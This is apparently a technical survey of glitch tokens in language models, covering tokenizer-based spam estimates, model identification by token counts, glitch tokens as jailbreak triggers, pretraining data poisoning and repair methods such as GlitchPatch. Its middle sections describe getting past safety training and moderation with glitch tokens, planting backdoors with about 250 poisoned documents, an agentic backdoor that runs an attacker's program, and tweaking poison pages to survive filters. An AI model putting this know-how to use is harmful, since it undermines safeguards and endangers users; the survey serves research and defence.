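Zhang and colleagues used token numbers to estimate how frequent the spam was. They trained tokenizers on four open corpora and fitted a curve to the results:

$$F(i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b}$$

Here *F(i)* is the estimated frequency of token number *i*, and *b* is negative because tokens with higher numbers are generally rarer. To estimate how much of the Chinese text belongs to a category *C*, they weight each token by its size in bytes, *S(i)*:

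$$R(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} F(i)\,S(i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{Chinese}} F(i)\,S(i)}$$

In a test on mC4, this gave an estimate of 3.13% polluted text, about 46% above the true figure of 2.14%. The breakdown by type of spam was even less accurate.

For GPT-4o, they used the Chinese name of a Japanese porn actress, which is token 185,946. The curve implies that the name makes up 0.000085% of the text. Since the name is only a small part of any page that mentions it, they estimated the share of such pages at 0.5%. To check this, they mixed pages containing the name into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, in which the name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o.

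The check shows that 0.5% could explain the token's number, but this figure applies to the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the text GPT-4o was trained on. The paper's introduction also presents it as a share of Chinese text, while in the check it is a share of a mostly English corpus, and these would be very different amounts of spam.

The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". But 您好 is token 188,633, so the curve gives the two nearly the same frequency. The ratio seems to come from the weighting by size, because the name is 15 bytes long and 您好 is six.

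### Whether the models saw the spam

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which use the same text tokens as GPT-5. The following month, a researcher used the models' embeddings to look for traces of the training text.

About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, with lengths around 2. Nearly all were special tokens that OpenAI had reserved but not used. The others included the unused byte values F5 to FF and token 20373, which has the bytes BE B3 E9 97 A8. These are the last five bytes of 澳门 ("Macau"), which is E6 BE B3 E9 97 A8 in UTF-8. Token 20373 is probably left over from the merges that produced this word, which must be very common in gambling spam. The researcher suspected mixed encodings, because the first two bytes are 境 in GBK and the other three are 门 in UTF-8, but leftover merges are a simpler explanation.

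The spam phrases, by contrast, had very long embeddings. The embedding of 这里只有精品 ("only fine things here") had a length of 212, compared with 247 for *accordingly*, the longest among English tokens. Ranking tokens by short embeddings, as Land and Bartolo do for many models, would miss these phrases.

Nobody has established why the embeddings are so long. Perhaps spam phrases nearly always appear among other spam, so training keeps pushing their embeddings in the same direction. This would fit the researcher's observation that the long embeddings resemble one another more than usual.

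To test what the models knew, the researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language. Each model had four tries per token. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases themselves were not too obscure to translate. The published results cover 49 entries:

| Model | Correct in all four tries | Two or three | One | None |
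|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |

Consistently correct translations are good evidence that a token was in the training text, because a model can hardly learn what a token means without seeing it. Some correct answers may still be lucky guesses, since a model that only associates a token with gambling could answer "lottery" and often be right.

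The researcher also concluded that tokens the models failed to recognise were unlikely to have been in the training data. This is much less certain. If a model translates a token correctly a quarter of the time, the chance that it fails four times in a row is

$$0.75^4 \approx 0.32$$

An embedding can also suggest that a model saw a token in training even if the model can't translate it. None of the five models ever translated 彩娱乐彩票, a lottery phrase, but its embedding in gpt-oss has a length of 208. If the phrase had never appeared in training, its embedding should be about as short as those of the reserved tokens. More likely, gpt-oss saw it too rarely, or in too few contexts, to learn its meaning.

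The researcher then looked for a possible source of the phrases. The models tended to give more correct answers for phrases with more search hits on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. GitHub hosts some spam and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so the models could have learned the phrases there. But phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too, which would produce the same correlation.

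Models sometimes learn the meaning of a token but not its spelling. When a researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

Another token in o200k, *€¦*, is probably a remnant of mojibake. An ellipsis (…) has the UTF-8 bytes E2 80 A6, which display as *â€¦* in Windows-1252. The tokenizer doesn't merge a letter with symbols that follow it, so *â* stays separate and *€¦* can become a token. GPT-4o mini treated this token as an ellipsis, which suggests it learned the garbled form as another way to write one.

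### Identifying a model by its tokens

Companies sometimes test new models anonymously, and a reseller may supply a different model from the one it advertises. Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. In *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, Świstak (2026) found that LongCat 2.0, made by the Chinese company Meituan, identified itself as Google's Gemini, and that Qwen2.5 identified itself as Claude. A one-line instruction made Claude Sonnet 5 introduce itself under an invented name.

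Glitch tokens can make a model's tokenizer hard to disguise. If a model can't repeat a string that is a glitch token in one vocabulary but splits into ordinary pieces in others, the model probably uses the first vocabulary. A correct repetition is weaker evidence that it uses a different one, because a model with the first vocabulary may have learned the token properly. Land and Bartolo used failed repetitions to investigate Mistral's closed models. During these tests, Mistral's "large" model also occasionally produced undocumented special tokens, which later appeared in the tokenizer of Mistral's 8x22B model.

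Token counts provide a test that doesn't depend on glitch tokens. Services that charge by the token usually report how many tokens a request used. The total includes hidden instructions, but subtracting the count for a fixed prompt *p* from the count for the same prompt followed by a string *s* removes them:

$$n(s) = N(p + s) - N(p)$$

Anyone can then compare *n(s)* with the counts from published tokenizers. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) applies this method to an anonymous model that appeared in February on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Some of the 17 test strings were:

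| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Eight Chinese characters | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Markers that GLM models use at the start of a text | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches with Pony Alpha, out of 17 | | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Six of the strings had the same token count in all four known tokenizers, so only eleven could distinguish them. GLM-4 matched on ten of these, and the others matched on four or five. GLM-4's only mismatch, on the emoji, led the tester to suspect a newer GLM model with a slightly changed tokenizer. The journalist 张 identifies Pony Alpha as GLM-5 in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*, which lists it among anonymous models whose makers later became known.

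The same method linked Ox Alpha to GLM. Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026 with instructions not to reveal its origin. According to 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026), a user compared ten models on eleven test strings. Ox Alpha's token counts matched GLM's on all eleven, while no other company's model matched on more than four. On a test with digits, Ox Alpha and GLM both used 29 tokens and DeepSeek used 98. Some people suspected Xiaomi instead because of a tokenizer error that reportedly resembled one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5 model, which shows that relying on a single quirk can be misleading.

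CTGT, a research firm, also found a match on eleven out of eleven strings, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. CTGT's other evidence included an error message that GLM models also return. Z.ai, which makes GLM and was formerly called Zhipu, then confirmed the identification in its announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, which describes the new model as "previously previewed as Ox Alpha".

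Token counts can identify a family of models but often not the exact one. Willison (2026) cites an experiment in which seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to three versions of GPT-6, had identical counts on all 31 test texts. A company can also adopt another company's tokenizer, or change its own between versions, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. To distinguish models more precisely, *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses the probabilities of different one-token answers, which can vary between models with the same tokenizer.

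## Glitch tokens and gibberish as adversarial triggers

Anyone who can identify a model's vocabulary can work out which of its tokens are probably glitch tokens, and could deliberately put one in a prompt. A trigger is a string that, when included in the input, changes a model's behaviour in a way an attacker wants. A junk string could become a trigger by accident if the model never learned the token properly and behaves unsafely when given it. An attacker could also create a trigger deliberately by publishing text that teaches future models to react to a chosen string. Evidence for one of these risks is little evidence for the other, because only the accidental kind depends on a flaw in the vocabulary and only the planted kind requires influence over the training data.

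### The case for and against

Land and Bartolo warn that undertrained tokens could make it easier to get past a model's safeguards by "pushing the model beyond its trained distribution". Nearly all safety training examples consist of well-trained tokens, so the model learns to refuse in the internal states that ordinary harmful requests produce. A glitch token causes unusual activity in the later layers, and the model has not been trained to refuse in that state.

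This may not matter much. The rest of a harmful request is still in plain words, which may be enough to make the model refuse. A confused model may also be useless to an attacker. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a tool that automatically searches for attack strings, treats glitch tokens as a nuisance because they make the model produce random noise. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that very common tokens can also weaken refusals when they appear in unusual contexts, so the problem isn't limited to undertrained tokens.

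A fair test would therefore use three versions of the same harmful requests. Let *b* be the share of unsafe answers to the plain requests, *w* the share when each request also contains a harmless rare word, and *g* the share when it contains a glitch token instead. Then

$$g - b = (w - b) + (g - w)$$

The first bracket is the effect of adding any odd string, and the second is the effect of the glitch token itself. Most published studies report only *g*.

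### Two very different unsafe rates

Tang and colleagues, who built the GlitchQuiz detector, reported the highest rate of unsafe output in a safety assessment presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Using what they call straightforward methods of exploitation, they measured an average rate of 96.36% across the models they evaluated. Editing the tokens' embeddings with a method called GlitchEdit lowered the rate to 2.87%. They informed nine leading AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

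Two months later, an overlapping team measured a much lower rate for *GlitchPatch*. They wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. They then repeated the test with four repair methods:

| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
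| Qwen3.8 27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

*GlitchPatch* reports following the earlier protocol and reproducing its findings, but 23.4% is only about a quarter of 96.36%. The choice of tokens probably explains part of the gap. The October test drew at random from all tokens that had failed a GlitchQuiz task, including many that the model can repeat and spell correctly and only miscounts. An attacker would pick the tokens that work best and could try several. If each attempt had an independent 23.4% chance of success, at least one of twelve attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests whatever the token, but the calculation shows how much a success rate can depend on the number of attempts allowed. The models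 and judging criteria may also differ.

GlitchEdit also performed differently in the two studies, removing 97% of the unsafe output in the August assessment and 62% in October. This is another reason not to treat either starting rate as a general property of glitch tokens.

Neither study gives the unsafe rate without the token, so we can't tell how many of these requests the models would have answered anyway. This is a serious gap, particularly for an older model such as Mistral 7B. The studies also didn't insert a harmless rare word for comparison. GlitchPatch comes close to supplying this second control, because it replaces a glitch token with tokens the model has learned that spell exactly the same string.

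With that change, the average unsafe rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1%. GlitchPatch failed to repair about 13% of the glitch tokens in these three models. If requests with those tokens still drew unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, they account for about half of the remaining 6.1%, and the rate with repaired tokens was about 3.4%. Most of the unsafe answers therefore seem to be caused by the token itself rather than the strangeness of the string. The drop with GlitchEdit is weaker evidence, because that method targets unsafe behaviour directly, and an edited embedding might simply make the model refuse more often.

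Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged the answers in the October test. It agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100 answers. A 7% error rate could account for most of an unsafe rate of 3% or 6%, but probably not for a drop of 17 percentage points.

### Transfer to other models

According to Tang and colleagues, glitch tokens also cause safety problems in models from other families, models with other tokenizers, and commercial and moderation systems. A moderation system screens requests to a chatbot or the chatbot's answers, so a string that disrupts both could get past two layers of protection.

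Untrained embeddings don't easily explain transfer between tokenizers, because a different tokenizer will usually split the string into ordinary pieces. Overlapping vocabularies may explain some of the transfer. For instance, Land and Bartolo list the same fragment of program code as an undertrained token in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3. Where the vocabularies don't overlap, the oddness of the string or the wording of the request must explain the effect. That would contradict the October results unless transfer is much weaker than the original effect. Testing each string alongside a harmless rare word in every model would settle this.

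Glitch tokens are not yet a high priority in security tools. The program garak, which scans language models for weaknesses, includes a test with 100 suspected glitch tokens, but the test is off by default. According to garak's documentation, these tokens make a model's performance less stable.

### Endless output and copying errors

Some glitch tokens cause problems by triggering very long answers, even when the content is harmless. These answers cost money when a provider charges by the token, and they can delay other work. *GlitchPatch* cites a 2026 bug report from OpenAI's developer forum about ChatGPT 6 repeating tokens in an endless loop. Ordinary input can also cause such loops.

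Copying errors are probably the more common problem, especially for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by reading files and web pages, running commands and using other programs. An agent constantly has to reproduce strings exactly, such as file names, usernames and database entries. To see how often glitch tokens interfere with this kind of work, the *GlitchPatch* researchers sampled 2,000 of them in each of five models and set three tasks for each token:

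| Task | Correct with the glitch token | Correct after repair with GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence exactly | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a function that uses the token as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |

The models failed at least one of the tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest share, at 67.4%, so a larger model gives little protection. Repair leaves the text unchanged, so the difference between the columns reflects errors that the tokens caused. The errors that remain after repair come partly from tokens that GlitchPatch couldn't fix, and perhaps partly from strings that are obscure or hard to copy however the tokenizer splits them.

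In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly describes an icon library for web developers when the library's name has a space in the middle. Without the space, the name becomes a glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts. A person would notice the mistake, but an agent might install the wrong software or write the wrong description into a document. The worst case is a wrong name that happens to belong to something else. An error that breaks a command is easier to deal with, because the agent receives an error message.

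Such tokens rarely matter in exam-style questions. In four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, with the highest share, 7.6%, among programming problems. Repairing the tokens changed the outcome of seven out of 489 questions. An agent that edits code or looks up customer records often has to get one particular string right, while the answer to most exam-style questions doesn't depend on any one string.

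Land and Bartolo point out that these strings can reach an agent deliberately as well as by accident, since agents read data from outside sources. An attacker who controls a web page or a database entry could include a name that the agent can't reproduce. The name might then be missing from a log or attached to the wrong account. Screening for undertrained tokens would not fully prevent this, because improbable pairs of well-trained partial-character tokens cause similar copying errors.

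### Planting a trigger

In data poisoning, an attacker changes a model's behaviour by adding material to its training data. A backdoor is a changed behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Web pages are an obvious means of poisoning because anyone can publish one and developers collect billions of them.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean a vast number of pages. The team trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned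 documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary.

The larger models trained on proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
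| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and with 250 or more poisoned documents the increase was over 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. In tests on the two smaller sizes, halving or doubling the usual amount of clean text made little difference.

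These results are compatible with the noise experiments by Ru and colleagues, in which random tokens made up 5% of the training data and did almost no damage. The training data in those experiments contained no cue that noise would follow readable text, whereas the poisoned documents place the same string at every switch from normal text to gibberish.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the extra clean text they are trained on. The trigger's rarity probably helps the attack too. Clean documents that never contain the string provide no examples of sensible text following it, so adding more of them does little to correct the association.

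### Other behaviours and further training

The same pattern held for a backdoor that made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At first the model sometimes also reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, but further training on clean text soon corrected that. The model's scores on standard tests hardly changed.

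They also planted backdoors during fine-tuning, teaching Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For *β* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n* examples, they fitted this curve to the success rate:

$$S(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

On the fitted curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, but the measurements show that a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

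The gibberish experiment has important limits. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and the largest model was small by current standards. Post-training might remove a backdoor, and none of the 72 models had any. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. But that test favoured the developer, because the extra training directly opposed the planted behaviour. An earlier study that they cite, in which 0.1% of the data was poisoned, found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training.

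### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour through a full training process in an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

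They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries:

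| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Models trained without poisoned data never issued the command, and the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger. The backdoor survived post-training, and the problem grew with model size, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

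The rates look high because an attack counts as successful if any of 32 tries works. A result of 10.5% is compatible with a success rate as low as one in 300 for a single attempt. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. The results for the rare string also varied between training runs. The 10.5% is an average of three runs, one of which reached 20.0%. A single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents gave 1.4%.

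The file path worked far better than the rare string, but this doesn't prove that ordinary strings are better triggers in general. The path was part of the user's request and clearly related to running commands, while the rare string was unrelated to the task it appeared in. The path trigger also worked equally well with paths not in the training data, so the models had learned a pattern rather than a list of strings.

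### Why attackers and researchers use rare strings

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the earliest attacks of this kind on language models used specific inserted words or characters, including a meaningless pair of letters. If the trigger is a string that nobody uses, the backdoor will not go off by accident, so a developer who tests the model on normal inputs sees nothing wrong. Such a string is also convenient for researchers, because any reaction to it must come from the poisoned documents.

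The attack only works if someone puts the string into the model's input. This is easy if the attacker is the user, and harder if the attacker wants to harm someone else. Harming someone else is easier when the model is an agent that reads web pages.

A model behaves unpredictably with a glitch token because it has learned too little about it, whereas a planted trigger works because the model has learned a specific response to it. Searching the embeddings for undertrained tokens is therefore unlikely to reveal a planted trigger, particularly one that the tokenizer splits into several common tokens. An undertrained token might make a good trigger, since clean text would hardly ever contradict the planted meaning, but an attacker would have to know the future model's tokenizer, and Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not.

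### Would quality filters catch the documents?

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. The figure of 250 is thus the number that must survive filtering, and an attacker would have to publish more. If a pipeline keeps a share *s* of such documents, the number required is

$$N = \frac{250}{s}$$

The strict DCLM-Baseline filter keeps about 2% of Common Crawl's text, so an attacker would need around 12,000 pages if the filter kept them as often as average text. Pages of random tokens would probably be kept less often. They mix scripts and languages, which may confuse a language classifier, and a perplexity filter would easily detect them. But an attacker could make the pages look more like normal text.

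Filters in real data pipelines can fail to remove deliberate junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes. Only 16.4% of the maze pages survived a public filtering pipeline, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9%. The faulty code survived 93.6% of the time, almost as often as real code (95.0%), even though two-thirds of the samples contained defects. The filters evidently check a document's form and not whether it makes sense.

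Some of this material has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one maze page in FineWeb. Although 564 is more than 250, these documents would create a backdoor only if many of them survived filtering and shared a rare string that consistently preceded the same kind of output.

Perplexity filters flag strange text, so they can miss poisoned examples written in fluent language. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on such examples, allowing it to wrongly flag up to 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Similarly, when *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested a gibberish detector on prompts for image-generating models, it flagged 70% of prompts whose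 triggers used look-alike characters, but only 4% to 6% of those with an inserted word.

A developer could instead search the corpus for rare strings, but the web is full of usernames, product codes and typos that occur only a few hundred times, and nearly all of them are harmless. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, and with the file-path trigger it contained no rare string. They consider it more practical to check what an agent is about to do, for example by running it in an isolated environment or asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks don't depend on recognising the trigger, and would also prevent some of the damage from a misread file name.

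## Repairing glitch tokens and preventing them

The obvious way to repair glitch tokens is to train the model on them, but this can damage what it has already learned. Zhang and colleagues, who built GlitchProber, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 requests to repeat a token. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, and its success rate on programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. The four published repairs therefore change only a small part of the model, or only its input:

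| Method | What it changes | When | Set-up time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activity in the later layers | Whenever the model runs | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | Once | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained branch | When the prompt contains a listed token | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | Before the model reads them | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

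The times are averages from *GlitchPatch*, which tested all four methods on the same ten models using eight A100 graphics processors. Every method first needs a list of the model's glitch tokens. Users of a closed chatbot can't apply any of the methods, because even GlitchPatch requires control over the token numbers. They can only change the text, for example by adding a space so that the tokenizer splits it differently.

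### Changing the model

GlitchProber can repair the tokens it detects as well as find them. It first runs the model on a random 10% of the normal tokens and records the activity of individual neurons in the MLPs of the later layers. It then picks out two groups of neurons. One group is active for more than 99% of the normal tokens, and the other is never active for any of them. When a glitch token comes up, GlitchProber adjusts the activity *a* of these neurons and lets the model continue from the corrected values:

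$$a_i' = \begin{cases} a_i + \beta & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is normally active} \\ a_i / \alpha & \text{if neuron } i \text{ is normally inactive} \end{cases}$$

The method calculates β and α from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens. It does not change attention, because altering how tokens relate to one another could disrupt the rest of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that corrections very close to the output made the repair less effective, so in Llama 2 they stopped at layer 28 of 32.

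GlitchProber repaired an average of 50.06% of the glitch tokens in five models with between 2.5 and 7.7 billion parameters, compared with 36.79% using fixed values for α and β. A general correction like this can't supply a spelling the model never learned, so the repaired tokens are probably ones it had partly learned. Such tokens would be common in this study because its broad repetition test flagged a fifth of Llama 2's vocabulary.

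GlitchEdit, by Tang and colleagues, changes the model's embedding table and requires no training. In the version that *GlitchPatch* tested, it mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, trying different proportions in steps of 10%. It keeps an edit only if the model then handles the token correctly. The edit doesn't slow the model down because it changes only stored numbers. In models that use one table for input and output, it also affects how likely the model is to write the token.

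Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, went back to training but kept the original model frozen. They add a branch to two of the weight matrices in each MLP of the later layers, using a common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If *W* is an original matrix, the model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Here *A* and *B* are narrow trainable matrices, *r* is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the change (it is unrelated to GlitchProber's α). The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. With *r* = 4 and ten layers, the branches add about 1.2 million parameters to Llama 2 7B, or 0.02% of the total.

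Fan and colleagues trained the branches on requests to repeat the listed tokens, paired with the correct answers. The repaired models then repeated an average of 86.88% of those tokens, ranging from 69.4% for Gemma 2B to 94.8% for Mistral 7B. The training examples used the same tokens and wording as the test, so the result shows that the branches can learn the answers, but not how well a model would handle the tokens in other sentences.

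The switch applies to the whole prompt, so one glitch token changes how the model processes every word around it. *GlitchPatch* tested the effect by putting repaired tokens into sentences and asking three models about the other words. GlitchCleaner lowered accuracy from 89.4% by only 0.5 percentage points, and the other methods lowered it by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

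GlitchPatch starts from the observation that a glitch token's string usually has other spellings made of well-trained tokens. The simplest way to use one would be to delete the BPE merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves its two parts separate. The researchers tried this on two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.8% | 40.7% |
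| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Glitch rate before | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Glitch rate after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

The glitch rate is the share of tokens in the vocabulary that fail at least one test of repeating, spelling or counting characters. In Qwen3.8, the deletions fixed about 12,000 glitch tokens but broke about 14,000 normal ones. Most of the vocabulary is normal tokens, so even a small percentage of them is a large number.

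Removing the merge that produces a glitch token can also break normal tokens, because BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8, *rastructure* is a glitch token, but BPE also uses it to build *Infrastructure*, which works normally. Without the merge for *rastructure*, the tokenizer splits *Infrastructure* into three tokens, and the model fails a test that it used to pass.

Deleting further merges to split glitch tokens into smaller pieces always broke more normal tokens, but didn't consistently fix more glitch tokens. Deleting one more level of merges raised the share of glitch tokens fixed to 44.2% in Qwen3.8 but lowered it to 33.1% in Llama 3.1.

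### Choosing a replacement

GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer unchanged and edits its output. The tokenizer still forms *rastructure* as a step toward building *Infrastructure*, which reaches the model as one token. Only when *rastructure* remains as a separate token in the output does GlitchPatch replace its ID with the IDs of other tokens that spell the same bytes, so the text is unchanged.

This avoids the damage to normal tokens, but it doesn't determine which replacement to use. Splitting each glitch token into the two parts that BPE merged fixed 38% to 44% of them in three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length.

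GlitchPatch searches for a replacement for each glitch token separately. The candidates include every sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes, even sequences that BPE would never have used to build the token. For *rastructure*, *ra* followed by *structure* would qualify if both were normal tokens in the vocabulary. To save time, GlitchPatch estimates each sequence's reliability from the failure rates of its tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens, then fully tests only the eight with the best estimates.

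The full test rewards a replacement for fixing errors, penalises it more heavily for causing new ones, and slightly penalises extra length. For a glitch token *g* and a replacement sequence *p*, its value is

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{|p|-1}{B}$$

The researchers use *m* = 12 test prompts, and the model passes *m*₊ of them with the original token. *N*_fix is the number of failures that the replacement fixes, and *N*_reg is the number of passes that it turns into failures. The last term depends on the number of tokens added, |*p*| − 1, which is at most *B* = 8. The default weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02.

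Suppose the model passes three prompts with the original token and fails nine. A three-token replacement fixes eight of the failures but breaks one of the passes. Its value is

$$\frac{8}{12} - 2\cdot\frac{1}{3} - 0.02\cdot\frac{2}{8} = -0.005$$

GlitchPatch rejects it because the value must be above 0.05. A replacement of the same length that fixed only six failures and broke nothing would have a value of 0.495.

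A replacement must also pass three tests, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. GlitchPatch then checks the best candidate on four new prompts. If the candidate fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the runner-up, because testing one candidate after another would eventually let one through by luck.

### What GlitchPatch achieves

Across ten models, GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5% in the small Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. The average glitch rate fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens.

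In Qwen3.8, 12.5% of the glitch tokens remained unfixed. For 5.0%, no other sequence of normal tokens spelled the same bytes within the length limit. Many of these are single bytes or very short strings. Another 5.6% had no replacement that helped enough, and 1.7% got a replacement that failed the final test. Tokens with more alternative spellings were easier to fix, with a success rate of 85.4% for those with one to three alternatives and 98.7% for those with more than fifty.

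Repeating, spelling and counting are artificial tasks, and GlitchPatch chooses its replacements using prompts of the same three kinds, so other tasks are a better test of the repair. Across the question, copying and coding tasks from the previous section, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. GlitchCleaner reached 57.9%, GlitchEdit 51.9% and GlitchProber 46.8%.

In ordinary passages, GlitchPatch also reduced the loss on the 32 tokens after a glitch token by an average of 3.8%. Those tokens were identical before and after the repair, so the improvement must come from the model processing the preceding text better.

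GlitchPatch changes only the model's input and leaves the glitch token's output embedding as it was, so the model may still be unable to generate that token. It can generate the same string using the replacement's tokens, which probably explains how it passes the repetition test. A developer has to rebuild the list of replacements after any change to the model or tokenizer, including fine-tuning.

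### Why the published repair rates disagree

The older methods did much worse in this comparison than in their creators' tests:

| Method | Creators' own test | *GlitchPatch*, all three tasks | *GlitchPatch*, repetition only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% | 22.9% |
| GlitchEdit | | 58.39% | 56.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% | 68.3% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 85.10% | 82.2% |

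The studies used different models, token lists and definitions of a glitch token. For these averages, Zhang et al. and Fan et al. used only a repetition test, mostly on models from 2023 and early 2024. The broader definition doesn't explain the lower rates, because both methods do slightly worse when only the tokens that failed repetition are counted.

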